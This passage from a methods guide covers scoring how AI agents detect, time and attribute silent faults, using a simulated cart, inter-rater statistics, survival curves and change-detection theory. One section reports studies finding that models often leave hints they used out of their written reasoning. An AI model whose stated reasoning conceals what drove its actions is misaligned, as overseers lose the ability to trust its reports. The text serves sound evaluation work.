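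"Unaware" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, had 31 people steer a cursor with a joystick and rotated the cursor's path in 79 percent of trials. The volunteers reported 67 percent of the rotations, and also reported one in 17 percent of undisturbed trials. They corrected even for the rotations they missed. When they reported no rotation, they were less confident the further the cursor had strayed. They had picked up something that their yes-or-no answers didn't show, which is a reason to keep a code for doubt between "none" and "problem stated".

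These findings show that even people, who have every opportunity to answer the question, don't report all of their corrections. They don't show that a language model corrects its actions the way a person corrects a hand movement.

### How to score an agent that says nothing

Suppose an agent writes only "Continuing" at every step and, after one reversed move, orders the cart west until it arrives. Testers disagree about whether it has noticed anything. Xu and colleagues count only what an agent puts into words, and Mazumder and Lia ask whether it "explicitly" indicated a problem. Requiring a statement has clear advantages because words are easier to code than motives, and a silent correction does not alert the cart's owner to controls that need repair. Behaviour can also change for reasons other than noticing, such as random variation in the model's choices.

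The case for counting behaviour is that written reasoning can leave out what drove an action. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models hints to the answers of test questions. According to the summary in *Mind the GAP*, models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning less than 20 percent of the time. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) cites work in which researchers could sometimes decode a model's answer before its written reasoning had begun. Training may contribute to these omissions. Developers reward reasoning largely for reaching a correct answer, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out, so a model has little incentive to describe accurately how it got there.

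If agents fail to mention a hint they used, they can presumably also fail to mention a reversed move they noticed. This affects comparisons between models as well as single runs. Kraishan's reasoning models changed their next action after a fault more often than their sibling models did, yet he coded them as noticing faults less often. Some of them may have noticed and not said so. He suggests adding behavioural signs of detection that don't depend on language.

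A tester can check whether a sentence the agent wrote affected its action by changing the sentence and letting the agent choose again. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), on models that control vehicles and robots, distinguishes actions that a model generates through its written reasoning from actions it generates alongside that reasoning. If the action depends on the reasoning, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" should change what the vehicle does. To run the same test on the cart, the tester saves the run at step 10, replaces "East and west are reversed on my cart" with a neutral sentence, and lets the model choose its order again. If it still orders west, the sentence wasn't necessary for the choice, though the agent may still have worked out the reversal, since the second cart's move remains in the transcript.

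The right policy depends on the purpose. Counting only statements is best for testing whether an agent will warn its user. If the question is whether the agent responds to wrong results, behaviour should count too, provided that it is rarer in control runs and unlikely in an agent with no memory of its last order. Under either policy, the entry for a silent agent should read "no statement" rather than "did not notice", because a transcript can't show that the agent failed to notice.

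### Asking without changing the run

Asking the agent whether anything is wrong, to find out if it has noticed, also hints that something might be. The agent is prompted to review its transcript, and because the question remains there for every later step, the rest of the run tests an agent that has been warned.

Pinet and Nozari's second experiment shows how much a pointed question can change answers. When volunteers had used the backspace key but denied making an error, the program asked whether they had tried to correct one. In 153 of 394 cases, they then said yes. The result doesn't show whether the question brought back a real memory or hinted at the expected answer. Volunteers also claimed corrections on 825 trials in which they had not used the backspace key.

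Language models, too, seem to do better when someone asks. Kraishan contrasts his ineffective instruction to check every result with earlier work by Sun and colleagues, in which a short disclaimer helped models detect silent errors. The models in Sun's study had to accept or reject a single output, whereas Kraishan's had to spot the anomaly in the middle of a task.

The tester can ask in a copy of the run instead. After the agent has seen the result of step 6, the tester saves the transcript and the simulator's state, copies both, and asks the question in the copy. The original run continues from the saved point and never contains the question. The tester records only the answer and discards the rest of the copy.

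Existing tools do most of this. Zhang and colleagues freeze a run just before a risky decision and give the saved context to several models in turn. Mazumder and Lia record every tool response and replay them all in later runs of the same task. A faithful copy must contain everything the agent would have had at that point, including any earlier reasoning that its software keeps.

The questions should give away as little as possible. The tester should start with "Describe your last move and its result" and ask "Was anything unexpected?" only after the agent has answered. Because a model's answers vary, the tester should ask in several copies of the run, and also at the matching step of control runs. If nine of ten copies report a problem after the reversed move but four of ten also report one after a normal move, a single "yes" is weak evidence. These answers should go in a separate column,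 headed "when asked", because they show what the agent can recognise once someone has raised the subject, but can't show that it had noticed beforehand.

### Checking the coders

A coder who knows that a run contains a fault will find signs of noticing more easily. Kraishan's judge, a language model, was therefore not told whether a trial contained a fault. It saw one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, and it coded fault-free trials in the same way. By contrast, Mazumder and Lia told their judge at the start of its instructions for coding detection that "a tool returned a faulty result", which could lead it to read an ordinary caveat as a detection.

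Full blinding is difficult with the cart because anyone who compares the commands with the positions can see the reversal. One remedy is to have one person code statements from the agent's text alone, with the positions and commands removed, and another person code the behaviour. Kraishan's narrow window also blinds the coder well, but it excludes a doubt that the agent voices two steps later.

The tester then needs two people to code the same sample independently. Their raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If each of two coders marks 90 percent of runs as "noticed", they will agree on 82 percent by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

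κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If those two coders agree on 86 percent of runs, κ is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

Agreement in Kraishan's study was also 86 percent, but κ was .69, because his two categories were more evenly balanced and chance agreement was only about 55 percent. He had started with three categories: no reaction, acknowledgement, and cases in which the agent noticed an anomaly and explained it away. One author coded a sample of 92 trials by hand without seeing the judge's labels, and κ was only .47. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, the author chose acknowledgement and the judge chose explained away. Merging those two categories reduced the disagreements to 13, and Kraishan based all his claims on the resulting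 two-category code.

Mazumder and Lia used two human coders. With only one, they could not have told whether disagreement with the judge meant a poor judge or an unclear distinction. On whether the agent detected the failure, the two people agreed with each other at κ = .75, and the judge agreed with them at .78 and .72, so it was about as reliable as a second person. On whether the agent had communicated uncertainty, the two people agreed at only .66, which suggests that this category was harder to apply.

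Mazumder and Lia's judge gave identical labels when it scored the same runs three times, but this doesn't show that the labels were correct, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on 160 samples, three judge models matched the human score between 76 and 77 percent of the time. These figures are raw accuracy, so without the chance rate they are hard to compare with a κ, which corrects for chance agreement.

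The low agreement score for Kraishan's three-way code is a problem for the cart sheet, because step 9 ("I may have miscounted") is the kind of remark his coders disagreed about. The tester can split the judgement into two yes-or-no questions, asking first whether the agent remarked that the result was unexpected and, if it did, whether it then dismissed the mismatch. Calculating κ separately for each question keeps the answers to the first usable even if the coders can't agree on the second.

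## Measuring the time to the first sign of noticing

The agent in the coded run read the camera at step 8, voiced a doubt at step 9 and named the fault at step 10. To turn these steps into delays, the tester has to decide when to start counting and what to count. The tester also has to handle agents that never notice the fault and agents that complain all the time.

### Three places to start the clock

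The clock can start at onset (step 4 in the cart run), at exposure (step 6), or at the first observation that reveals the fault. The cart's display reveals the swap as soon as the step-6 move ends, so in this run the last two starting points coincide, and the agent can react at step 7 at the earliest. Subtracting the starting step gives these delays:

| Clock starts at | Reads the camera | Voices a doubt | Names the fault |
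|---|---|---|---|
| Onset (step 4) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Exposure (step 6) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First revealing observation (end of step 6) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Measuring delay from onset has the advantage that the tester sets the onset, so the agent cannot change it. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for software that protects power lines, measures delay from the start of an electrical fault to the first stretch of data that the software correctly flags. This works for power lines because a short circuit shows up in the measurements almost at once. The cart agent, however, may not give an affected order until long after onset. If its route had taken it north for five more steps, its delay from onset would have been five steps longer, even though it would have noticed just as quickly once an order was affected. Measuring from onset can also reward a false alarm. An agent that writes at step 5 that the cart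 is misbehaving gets a delay of 1, even though the swap has not yet affected anything.

Measuring from exposure avoids both problems, but exposure depends on what the agent chooses to do. Two of the four faults in Kraishan's experiments, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, took effect only if the agent called a particular tool, which happened in 71 and 74 percent of trials. He left out the other trials, and acknowledges that the agent's own choices led it to the fault in those that remain. A tester who measures from exposure should therefore report how many runs reached it. A control run has no exposure, but the tester can use a matching step, the first time after the assigned onset that the agent gives an order the fault would have affected.

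The revealing observation can come many steps after exposure. Suppose the cart's display refreshed only after steps 4, 8 and 12. The agent would order east at steps 6, 7 and 8, and only then see the cart at (1, 3) instead of (7, 3). If it reported a problem at step 9, its delay would be 3 from exposure but only 1 from the revealing observation, because it reacted at the first opportunity. In He and colleagues' runs with a dropped booking change, many agents never read the booking again, so those runs have no revealing observation to measure from and need to be counted separately.

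The simulator can find the revealing observation automatically. After each step, it computes what the agent would have seen if the intended action had taken effect from the same state, and timing starts at the first mismatch. In a random environment, the tester also needs a rule for how unlikely an observation must be to count as a mismatch. A mismatch shows that the evidence was available to the agent, but not that the agent knew enough to interpret it.

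A tester who plants a fault knows its onset and the agent's exposure to it for certain, but the starting point of an unplanted error is open to dispute. Wang and colleagues had a language model read failed runs and mark where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it, and when the failure appeared. At the median, the error entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and the gap between error and failure lasted 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, contrary evidence appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. The model's marks often differed from those of human labellers, who had recorded the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, the model placed the origin earlier than the labellers did.

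### Steps, affected actions and seconds

The agent in the coded run gave two affected orders, at steps 6 and 7, before it read the camera. It spent steps 8 and 9 investigating and named the fault at step 10, so its acknowledgment took four steps but only two affected actions. Counting steps would penalise an agent for investigating before it speaks, which counting affected actions avoids. But the count of affected actions doesn't rise while the agent takes unaffected ones, so an agent that hasn't noticed the fault could drive north for ten steps without adding to it.

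Wall-clock time depends on server load, how long the model reasons and how slow its tools are, as well as how quickly the model notices a problem. This makes it a poor way to compare models, but it matters to an operator whose losses mount by the minute. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks and IT services, defines time to detection as the seconds from the start of an incident, as set by the benchmark, to the first correct signal or discriminating query. A query is behaviour and a signal may be a statement, so the measure uses whichever comes first.

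In live systems these times can be long. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one company's agent software, reports that detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair. People found about 70 percent of the failures, mostly by reading what the system had sent them, so these times largely reflect how long people took to notice. Such a study also includes only failures that someone found, so the longest-lasting ones are missing.

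The choice of clock depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Start | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how fast agents respond to evidence | First revealing observation | Steps |
| Count the wrong actions before the agent notices | Exposure | Affected actions |
| Estimate how long equipment would run with an unnoticed fault | Onset | Wall-clock time |
| General comparison of agents | Exposure | Steps |

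Counting steps from exposure is the best default because it requires no judgement about what the agent could have known, and control runs have a matching step. If the log records the step number and time of every event, readers can calculate the other delays.

Each run also needs separate times for the first sign of noticing in the agent's behaviour and the first in its messages. The coded run has a behavioural delay of 2 steps and an acknowledgment delay of 4. A single time to the first sign of any kind would be 2, which would mislead an owner who relies on the agent's messages, since they would hear nothing for another two steps. An agent that silently steers to the goal has a behavioural time but no verbal one, so its verbal record is incomplete in the same way as that of an agent that noticed nothing.

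### Runs that end before the agent notices

Suppose we time ten runs on the exposure clock and get these invented results. In five runs, the agent noticed at steps 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6. The other five ended without a sign of noticing, at steps 3, 8, 10, 10 and 10. In the run that ended at step 8, the agent would have taken more than eight steps to notice, if it was ever going to. Statisticians call such a run right-censored.

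Earlier studies of language models have treated other events this way. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) followed conversations in which a user kept challenging a correct answer, and recorded the round in which the model first gave a wrong one. Each conversation has two entries, a time T and an indicator δ, and each cart run needs the same two. If the model gave a wrong answer, δ is 1 and T is the round of its first wrong answer. If it stayed correct for all eight rounds, δ is 0 and the conversation is censored at round 8.

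The easiest summary is the mean over the runs in which the agent noticed the fault, (1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 6) / 5 = 3.0 steps. This mean ignores the other half of the runs and can improve when the agent gets worse. If the agent had missed the fault in the runs where it took 4 and 6 steps, the mean would fall to 1.7. *EvEMTBench* calculates its delays only for detected faults, so they should be read alongside its rate of missed detections.

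The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses every run for as long as it lasts. For each step j, let nⱼ be the number of runs that are still going and have shown no earlier sign, and dⱼ the number in which the agent notices at that step. The estimated chance of passing the step without noticing is 1 − dⱼ/nⱼ. Multiplying these chances gives the share of runs still without a sign after step t:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), over all steps j ≤ t

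| Step | At risk (n) | Noticed (d) | Ended unnoticed | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.583 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.467 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.467 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.467 |

A run that ends before the agent notices the corruption doesn't lower S, but it leaves fewer runs at risk, so each later detection lowers S by a larger fraction. At step 4, for example, one detection among six runs at risk multiplies S by 5/6.

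The median is the first step at which S falls to one half or below, which here is step 6. It is twice the mean among noticers. The estimate can't give an ordinary mean, because nobody knows when the last agents would have noticed, if ever. It can give a mean restricted to the first ten steps, which is the area under the curve:

(1 × 1) + (1 × 0.9) + (2 × 0.7) + (2 × 0.583) + (4 × 0.467) ≈ 6.3 steps

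On average, 6.3 of the first ten steps pass before the agent notices. The restricted mean is useful for weak agents, whose curve may never reach one half and so give no median. The same problem occurs in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), which reports 84,540 runs of a task modelled on the marshmallow test. The agent could claim a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. More than 80 percent of runs ended without a claim, so there is no median time to claim over all runs. The paper's reported median of about 17 steps covers only the runs in which the agent claimed the small reward, which it describes as those who "fail".

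Ten runs also give a very imprecise estimate. By Greenwood's formula, the standard error of S at step 6 is about 0.17, which gives a rough 95 percent interval of 0.14 to 0.79. Repeating the same few tasks narrows the interval less than the same number of independent runs would, because runs of one task tend to resemble each other. Kraishan allowed for this in his intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single trials, and a cart tester can do the same with S.

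### When an early ending is not neutral

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that an agent whose run ended would have gone on to notice at the same rate as the agents still running. This is reasonable when the step limit ended the run, since the limit doesn't depend on what the agent was about to do, but doubtful when the agent ended the run itself. An agent that declares the task complete may never check its results, in which case more steps would have made little difference. An agent that gives up may have noticed the fault and not mentioned it. The tester can investigate by asking the agent about its last move in a copy of the run saved when the agent stopped.

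Suppose the agent gave up in the run that ended at step 3 and declared success in the run that ended at step 8. These are competing events, because they rule out the event the tester is waiting for. A competing-events analysis keeps a running total for each way a run can turn out. At each step, the total for noticing grows by the share of runs in which nothing has happened yet, multiplied by the fraction of those runs in which the agent notices at that step. Before step 4, the agent has noticed in three runs and given up in one, so six of the ten runs remain, a share of 0.6. If the agent notices in one of those six at step 4, the total for noticing grows by 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1.

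After ten steps the totals are 0.5 for noticing, 0.2 for stopping first and 0.3 for neither. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of noticing is 1 − 0.467, or about 0.53. The difference is small here because only two agents stopped early. It would be much larger if eight of ten agents stopped at step 1 and one of the remaining two noticed at step 2. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would then be 0.5, although only one of the ten agents had noticed.

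The 10 percent figure applies to agents that are free to stop, and the 50 percent figure applies to hypothetical agents that can't. The 50 percent figure is correct only if the eight agents that gave up were otherwise no different from the two that continued. The running totals are therefore the better main result for most purposes when agents can end their own runs. A run counts as noticing if the agent reports the fault in the same message in which it gives up.

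This analysis needs the correct reason each run ended, which the transcript may not show. Wang and colleagues examined the records of 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A tester who read only the last message would have counted these crashes as completed tasks.

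### An agent that always complains

A delay means little without the alarm rate, which is the share of control runs in which the agent shows the same kind of sign within the same number of steps, counted from the point that matches the start of the fault. For example, an agent that writes "something is wrong" at every step has a delay of zero, but its alarm rate is 100%.

Statisticians have studied this trade-off as quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the standard problem. Measurements X₁, X₂ and so on arrive one at a time. They follow one distribution, f₀, before measurement γ and another, f₁, from γ onwards, and γ is unknown. A rule decides after each measurement whether to raise the alarm, and τ is the measurement at which it does. An alarm before γ is a false alarm.

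Early control charts in factories compared only the latest measurement with fixed limits. Page's CUSUM (for "cumulative sum") adds up the evidence instead:

W₀ = 0, Wₙ₊₁ = max(0, Wₙ + log[f₁(Xₙ₊₁) / f₀(Xₙ₊₁)])

W increases with each measurement that is more likely after the change than before it, and decreases with each that is less likely, but never falls below zero. The rule raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

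Suppose the cart's wheels slip, so that an eastward or westward move goes wrong with probability 0.05 when there is no fault and 0.95 when there is one. (These figures are invented too.) A wrong move adds log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, to W, and a normal move subtracts the same amount. One wrong move raises the alarm if b = 2, and two in a row raise it if b = 5.

| Threshold b | Average moves to a false alarm (no fault) | Average moves to an alarm (fault) |
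|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 420 | 2.16 |

Waiting for about one more move makes false alarms 21 times rarer.

No rule gives the shortest delay for every possible γ. A rule that always raises the alarm at step 6 can't be beaten when the fault happens to start at step 6, and is useless otherwise. Lorden, whose early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, therefore judged rules by their worst case. His criterion considers only rules whose false alarm rate stays within a limit α:

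1 / E∞[τ] ≤ α

Here E∞[τ] is the average time to an alarm when no change ever comes. Among these rules, the best is the one with the smallest worst-case delay:

sup over γ of ess sup E_γ[(τ − γ + 1)⁺ | X₁, …, X_γ₋₁]

E_γ is the average when the change comes at γ, and the superscript plus sets negative values to zero. "Sup" takes the worst case over the time of the change, and "ess sup" takes the worst case over the measurements before it. An alarm at the first changed measurement has a delay of 1, as in the ten cart runs.

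Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM approaches the best possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rare, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal. Both results assume independent measurements with known distributions. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when W is zero, because a higher W can only make the alarm come sooner. The delays in the table are measured with W starting at zero, so they are worst-case delays.

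A language model has no b that the tester can read off or adjust, so the tester measures its delay together with its alarm rate in control runs. Suppose agent A has a median delay of 1 step and an alarm rate of 40 percent, while agent B has a median delay of 3 steps and an alarm rate of 2 percent. B may be reading the same evidence as A and waiting for more of it, so these figures don't show that A is better at detecting faults. The tester can rank two agents fairly only if one is at least as good on both measures and better on one, or if their alarm rates are similar.

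Some alarms in faulty runs come before exposure. The simplest approach is to count these as false alarms and leave those runs out of the delay estimate. Pollak's criterion, proposed as a milder alternative to Lorden's, also averages the delay only over cases with no earlier alarm. Alarms before exposure can't replace control runs, however. *EvEMTBench* counts false alarms only in the stretches before and after a fault, which, according to its description of the metric, do not cover harmless events such as routine switching. Similarly, an agent that raises a false alarm every time the cart bumps into a wall may raise none before exposure if the cart hasn't yet reached a wall.

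These criteria assume that the change is permanent. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that if a fault lasts only a few steps, an alarm after it has passed may be worthless. For such faults, the share of agents that notice in time is more informative than the average delay.

### Detection rates with and without an error message

Kraishan's October 2026 study shows how much the alarm rate matters in practice. He took 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated file systems, travel agencies and trading accounts run as ordinary Python programs. Six models attempted each task twice in each of five conditions, one without a fault. Another 480 trials tested a change to the prompt, bringing the total to 1,920. The fault took effect at most once per trial, and later calls worked normally. He excluded trials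 in which the fault never took effect, leaving 1,694 for analysis.

A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each produced an explicit error. The fourth fault returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with an item missing.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
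| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| Correct result, no fault | 306 | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The rates for the three explicit errors were within one percentage point of one another, although the errors called for different responses. Timing doesn't explain the gap between errors and wrong values, because timeouts and wrong values both took effect at a median of step 2, and agents still treated 91.6 percent of the timeouts as a problem. The last row covers only trials in which the tool call succeeded. In other fault-free trials, the environment produced an error of its own, such as a failed login, and agents rightly treated 90 percent of those errors as problems.

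Some of the 58.8 percent are presumably remarks that the agent would have made anyway. Let d be the share of wrong values that agents really detect and f the share of trials in which they would report a problem regardless. If the two are independent, the observed rate is d + (1 − d)f. Solving for d gives a correction that is not in Kraishan's paper, which reports the plain difference of 32 points:

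d = (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

For explicit errors, the same calculation gives 0.88.

The independence assumption may well be wrong. An agent that comments on every oddity probably also catches more wrong values, in which case the correction subtracts too much. Of the trials in which agents would have complained anyway, d would be 0.59 if they detected the fault in all of them and 0.32 if they detected it in none of them. The correction also assumes that the 26.8 percent from fault-free trials applies to faulty ones. The estimate of 0.44 is therefore a rough middle value, but it is still a better estimate than 58.8 percent of how often agents saw that the value was wrong.

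Kraishan measured rates rather than delays. His judge read only the agent's next reply, so he measured only the first step of the curve, in the terms of the ten-run example. His silent fault is also an observation fault, because it corrupts the tool's result rather than the agent's action and leaves the environment exactly as a successful call would. Agents may notice a silently dropped or exchanged action more or less often than they notice this fault. He tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in versions with and without extended reasoning. None was a frontier model of late 2026, so the percentages don't show what the strongest agents can do.

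### Telling the agent to check

Kraishan used the 480 extra trials to test how the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to an instruction to check each tool result. Detection rose by 0.6 points in the version without extended reasoning and 2.5 points in the version with it, but neither change was statistically significant. Detection of wrong values fell from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. False alarms did not change, so the instruction does not seem to have made the agents more perceptive or more suspicious.

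An older study, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), found a large effect from warning models that a tool could be wrong. It gave five models, now long superseded, a broken calculator's output for 300 arithmetic problems. The calculator changed a digit, the size or the sign of the right answer. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised the share of correct answers from 46 to 81 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 60 to 84 percent for Command-R+. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 86 to 89 percent.

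Accuracy on problems with a broken calculator doesn't measure false alarms, so Sun and colleagues also mixed the 300 wrong outputs with 300 correct ones and asked the models to accept or reject each. The smaller models had trusted the calculator too much, but after warnings of this kind they rejected more of its outputs, including many correct ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 79 to 86 percent when it answered at once, but fell from 70 to 67 percent when it reasoned first. For these models, a warning worked partly like a lower threshold b, in that they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

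Kraishan's explanation is that his agents had to spot the anomaly in the middle of a task. That can't be the full explanation, because in another of Sun's tests the warning did little even though the models also judged single outputs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to accept or reject the next action of a simulated household robot, or the labels its vision system had given to objects. The warning changed their F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false rejections, by two points or less in seven of eight comparisons. A warning may help most when the model can work out the right answer, as it often can with arithmetic.

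For the robot's actions, a checklist of specific ways to fail gave the best score in all four comparisons. It raised Gemini's score from 49 to 63 when the model answered without reasoning first. A comparable checklist item for the cart agent would be "after ordering east, check that the column number has gone up by one". With this item, the agent also knows where to look, so the tester should report runs that use it separately and include it in the control runs too.

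## Scoring what the agent blames

In the coded cart run, the agent wrongly blamed its own counting at step 9, then correctly blamed its controls at step 10. The cause an agent settles on affects which remedy it tries. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents in faulty environments, calls diagnosis the main bottleneck. The scores below assume that the agent could have told the possible causes apart.

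### Five answers and where they meet

| Answer | What the cart agent might write |
|---|---|
| Effector | "East and west are reversed on my cart." |
| Environment | "The floor must slope to the west." |
| Observation | "The display is showing the wrong column." |
| Own mistake | "I must have ordered west." |
| No cause given | "The cart went the wrong way." |

The last sentence describes a symptom, so it counts towards detection but not attribution. "I can't tell whether it is the controls or the floor" also goes in the last row, but the coder should mark it separately, because it may be the best possible answer with only one cart. *CARE* (2026), which describes how customer-service agents can learn from their failures, keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label for the same reason. Its method replays a failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If the replays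 don't isolate a cause, the failure keeps that label, because forcing an answer could teach the model to work around a broken tool.

Coders need a rule for separating the agent's mistakes from the effector's. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from datasheets, uses a rule set in advance. It attributes an error to the tool if the tool returns wrong content, and to the agent's reasoning if the agent calls the wrong tool, misreads the conditions attached to a value or skips its cross-check. A cart agent might write that it should have looked at the camera sooner. Looking late is a real mistake, but it didn't cause the cart to turn round, so the coder should score what the agent gives as the cause of the first abnormal result.

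Some mistakes look exactly like effector faults. In an example from *My FAULT* (2026), which uses an agent's diagnosis of its own steps in training, an agent tried three times to heat a tomato and each time read "Nothing happens." A dropped command could produce the same message, but the agent had tried twice before reaching the microwave and once after closing its door. The diagnosis put about 89 percent of the penalty on these three attempts. It also put some on the later step that led to the correction, when the agent examined the tomato and found it cold.

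An answer can also name the right category but the wrong mechanism. If east and west are reversed, an agent that says "my controls are dead" correctly blames the effector but misdescribes the fault. *BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reflect on their failures, gives 2 points for the right root cause, 1 for the right general area and 0 for a different or uselessly vague answer. Separate columns for category and mechanism keep more information than a single score, as with the three-point scale for noticing. Scores also depend heavily on how much detail is required. *CUADebug* (2026), on agents that operate computers, found that naming both the exact cause and the exact step was much harder than naming a broad family of errors.

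### Four ways to obtain an answer

The tester can wait for the agent to name a cause without being asked. This doesn't disturb the run, but many agents never name one, and in the 30 failed AgentPerturb runs no agent suspected that its input had been altered. Agents that do name a cause may be the ones that find the fault easy to explain. If 10 of 40 agents name a cause and 8 are right, the tester should report both 8 of 10 and 8 of 40.

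Every agent will give an answer if questioned after the run. In human studies, the concern is that people forget. Dahm and Rieger (2019), in *Errors in Imagined and Executed Typing*, had typists stop and report each error at once, because people in an earlier study had reported theirs only after typing a whole proverb. A language model still has its transcript, so it forgets less, but it can use the transcript to work out a cause that it never considered during the run. Its account of its own behaviour may also be wrong. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether models can tell if outside information, such as a tool's output, influenced their answers. For several kinds of information that had made no difference, Qwen3-8B said in about half of cases that the information had influenced its answer. No frontier model was accurate for every kind of information.

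The tester can save copies of the run at several steps and ask the agent in each copy, "What explains the last result?" The answers show when the agent's explanation changes. Any list of options should include "nothing unusual" and be in random order.

The tester can also ask for a probability for each cause, which lets an agent say it is unsure whether the controls or the floor is to blame. But the list of causes may suggest an explanation the agent hadn't thought of, and the probabilities may have little relation to its behaviour. To check them, the tester can ask ten copies of the run to name a single cause. If the agent gives the floor a probability of 0.5 but nine of the ten copies name it, the stated probability understates how strongly the agent favours that answer.

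Finally, the tester can infer what the agent blames from the test or remedy it chooses. An agent that reads the camera probably doubts the display, and one that moves the second cart is probably comparing the controls with the floor. This method works for agents that write nothing, but the agent may be choosing out of habit, and one remedy can suit several causes. For example, ordering west compensates for both swapped controls and a reversing floor.

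A new situation can show which explanation the agent is acting on. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to diagnose agents from outside. Its program proposes a cause for a failure, builds new tasks in which that cause should produce the same error, and runs the agent on them. Human reviewers accepted 90 percent of the resulting descriptions that the program had assigned and rejected 83 percent of similar but wrong ones.

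### What a change of context reveals

Suppose you throw a stone with your right hand and it falls short. *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (Berniker and Kording, 2008) points out that the stone may be heavier than you thought or your arm weaker. As in the limb-switching experiments, only a correction for the stone should carry over to your other arm. Moving the same arm without the stone gives a second test, because a correction for the arm should still apply and one for the stone should not.

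The same reasoning predicts how a cart agent will act just after it has encountered reversed moves. The tester either moves the first cart to a new floor or gives the agent the second cart on the old floor, then watches the agent's first order.

| What the agent blames | First cart, new floor | Second cart, old floor |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of the first cart | Reversed | Normal |
| Floor | Normal | Reversed |
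| Display | Normal | Normal |
| Its own slip | Normal | Normal |

The orders can't distinguish the last two rows, but an agent that blames the display should keep checking the camera. The last row assumes a random slip. *Causal inference, prediction and state estimation in sensorimotor learning* explains that people should not recalibrate their movements after such errors, because random variation is unpredictable and adapting to it would make behaviour unstable.

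Berniker and Kording built a model that estimates both the body and the world and uses Bayes' rule to divide each movement error between them. The parameter α sets the world's uncertainty relative to the body's. They used 0.4 for most results, so when both could explain an error equally well, the model attributed more of it to the body.

In one of the published experiments used to test the model, people learned to reach accurately in a rotating room, which pushes a moving arm sideways. After the room had stopped, they reached with the other arm, and their paths were slightly rotated, as if they still expected a little of the push. The model's typical error in predicting these paths was 3.81 millimetres, compared with 10.0 for a version that attributed errors only to the world and 16.7 for one that attributed them only to the body. In another experiment, with a weight strapped to the arm,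 the model's advantage over the world-only version almost disappeared (16.46 millimetres against 17.28). The support for dividing blame between body and world is therefore uneven. It is also indirect, because it comes from how people moved and not from statements about what they thought had gone wrong.

A follow-up, *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances*, adds that people can store what they learn about the world and retrieve it later, and that it may apply only in certain circumstances. An agent that blames the floor should likewise steer normally on a new floor and reverse its orders again when it returns to the old one. An agent that has lost track of the fault would steer normally on both.

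### When reports and behaviour disagree

Logan and Crump's *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010) is the closest human experiment to an attribution test for corrupted actions. Skilled typists typed words while a computer sometimes changed what appeared on the screen, either inserting errors into words they had typed correctly or correcting errors they had made. The experimenters asked the typists to report their errors and measured their typing speed.

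| Keys pressed | Screen showed | What typists tended to report | Typing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No error | No slowing |
| Right | Error inserted by the computer | Their own error | No slowing |
| Wrong | Error | Their own error | Slower |
| Wrong | Right, after the computer's correction | No error | Slower |

The typists accepted blame for the computer's errors and took credit for its corrections. Their reports matched what appeared on the screen, but their typing speed depended on the keys they had actually pressed. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* (Rieger and Bart, 2016) summarises Logan and Crump's explanation, which involves two control loops. The outer loop checks whether the intended word has appeared on the screen, and the inner loop uses touch and the feel of movement to check that the fingers hit the right keys.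 Dahm and Rieger found that ten-finger typists reported about twice as many errors when they could see the screen as when it was covered.

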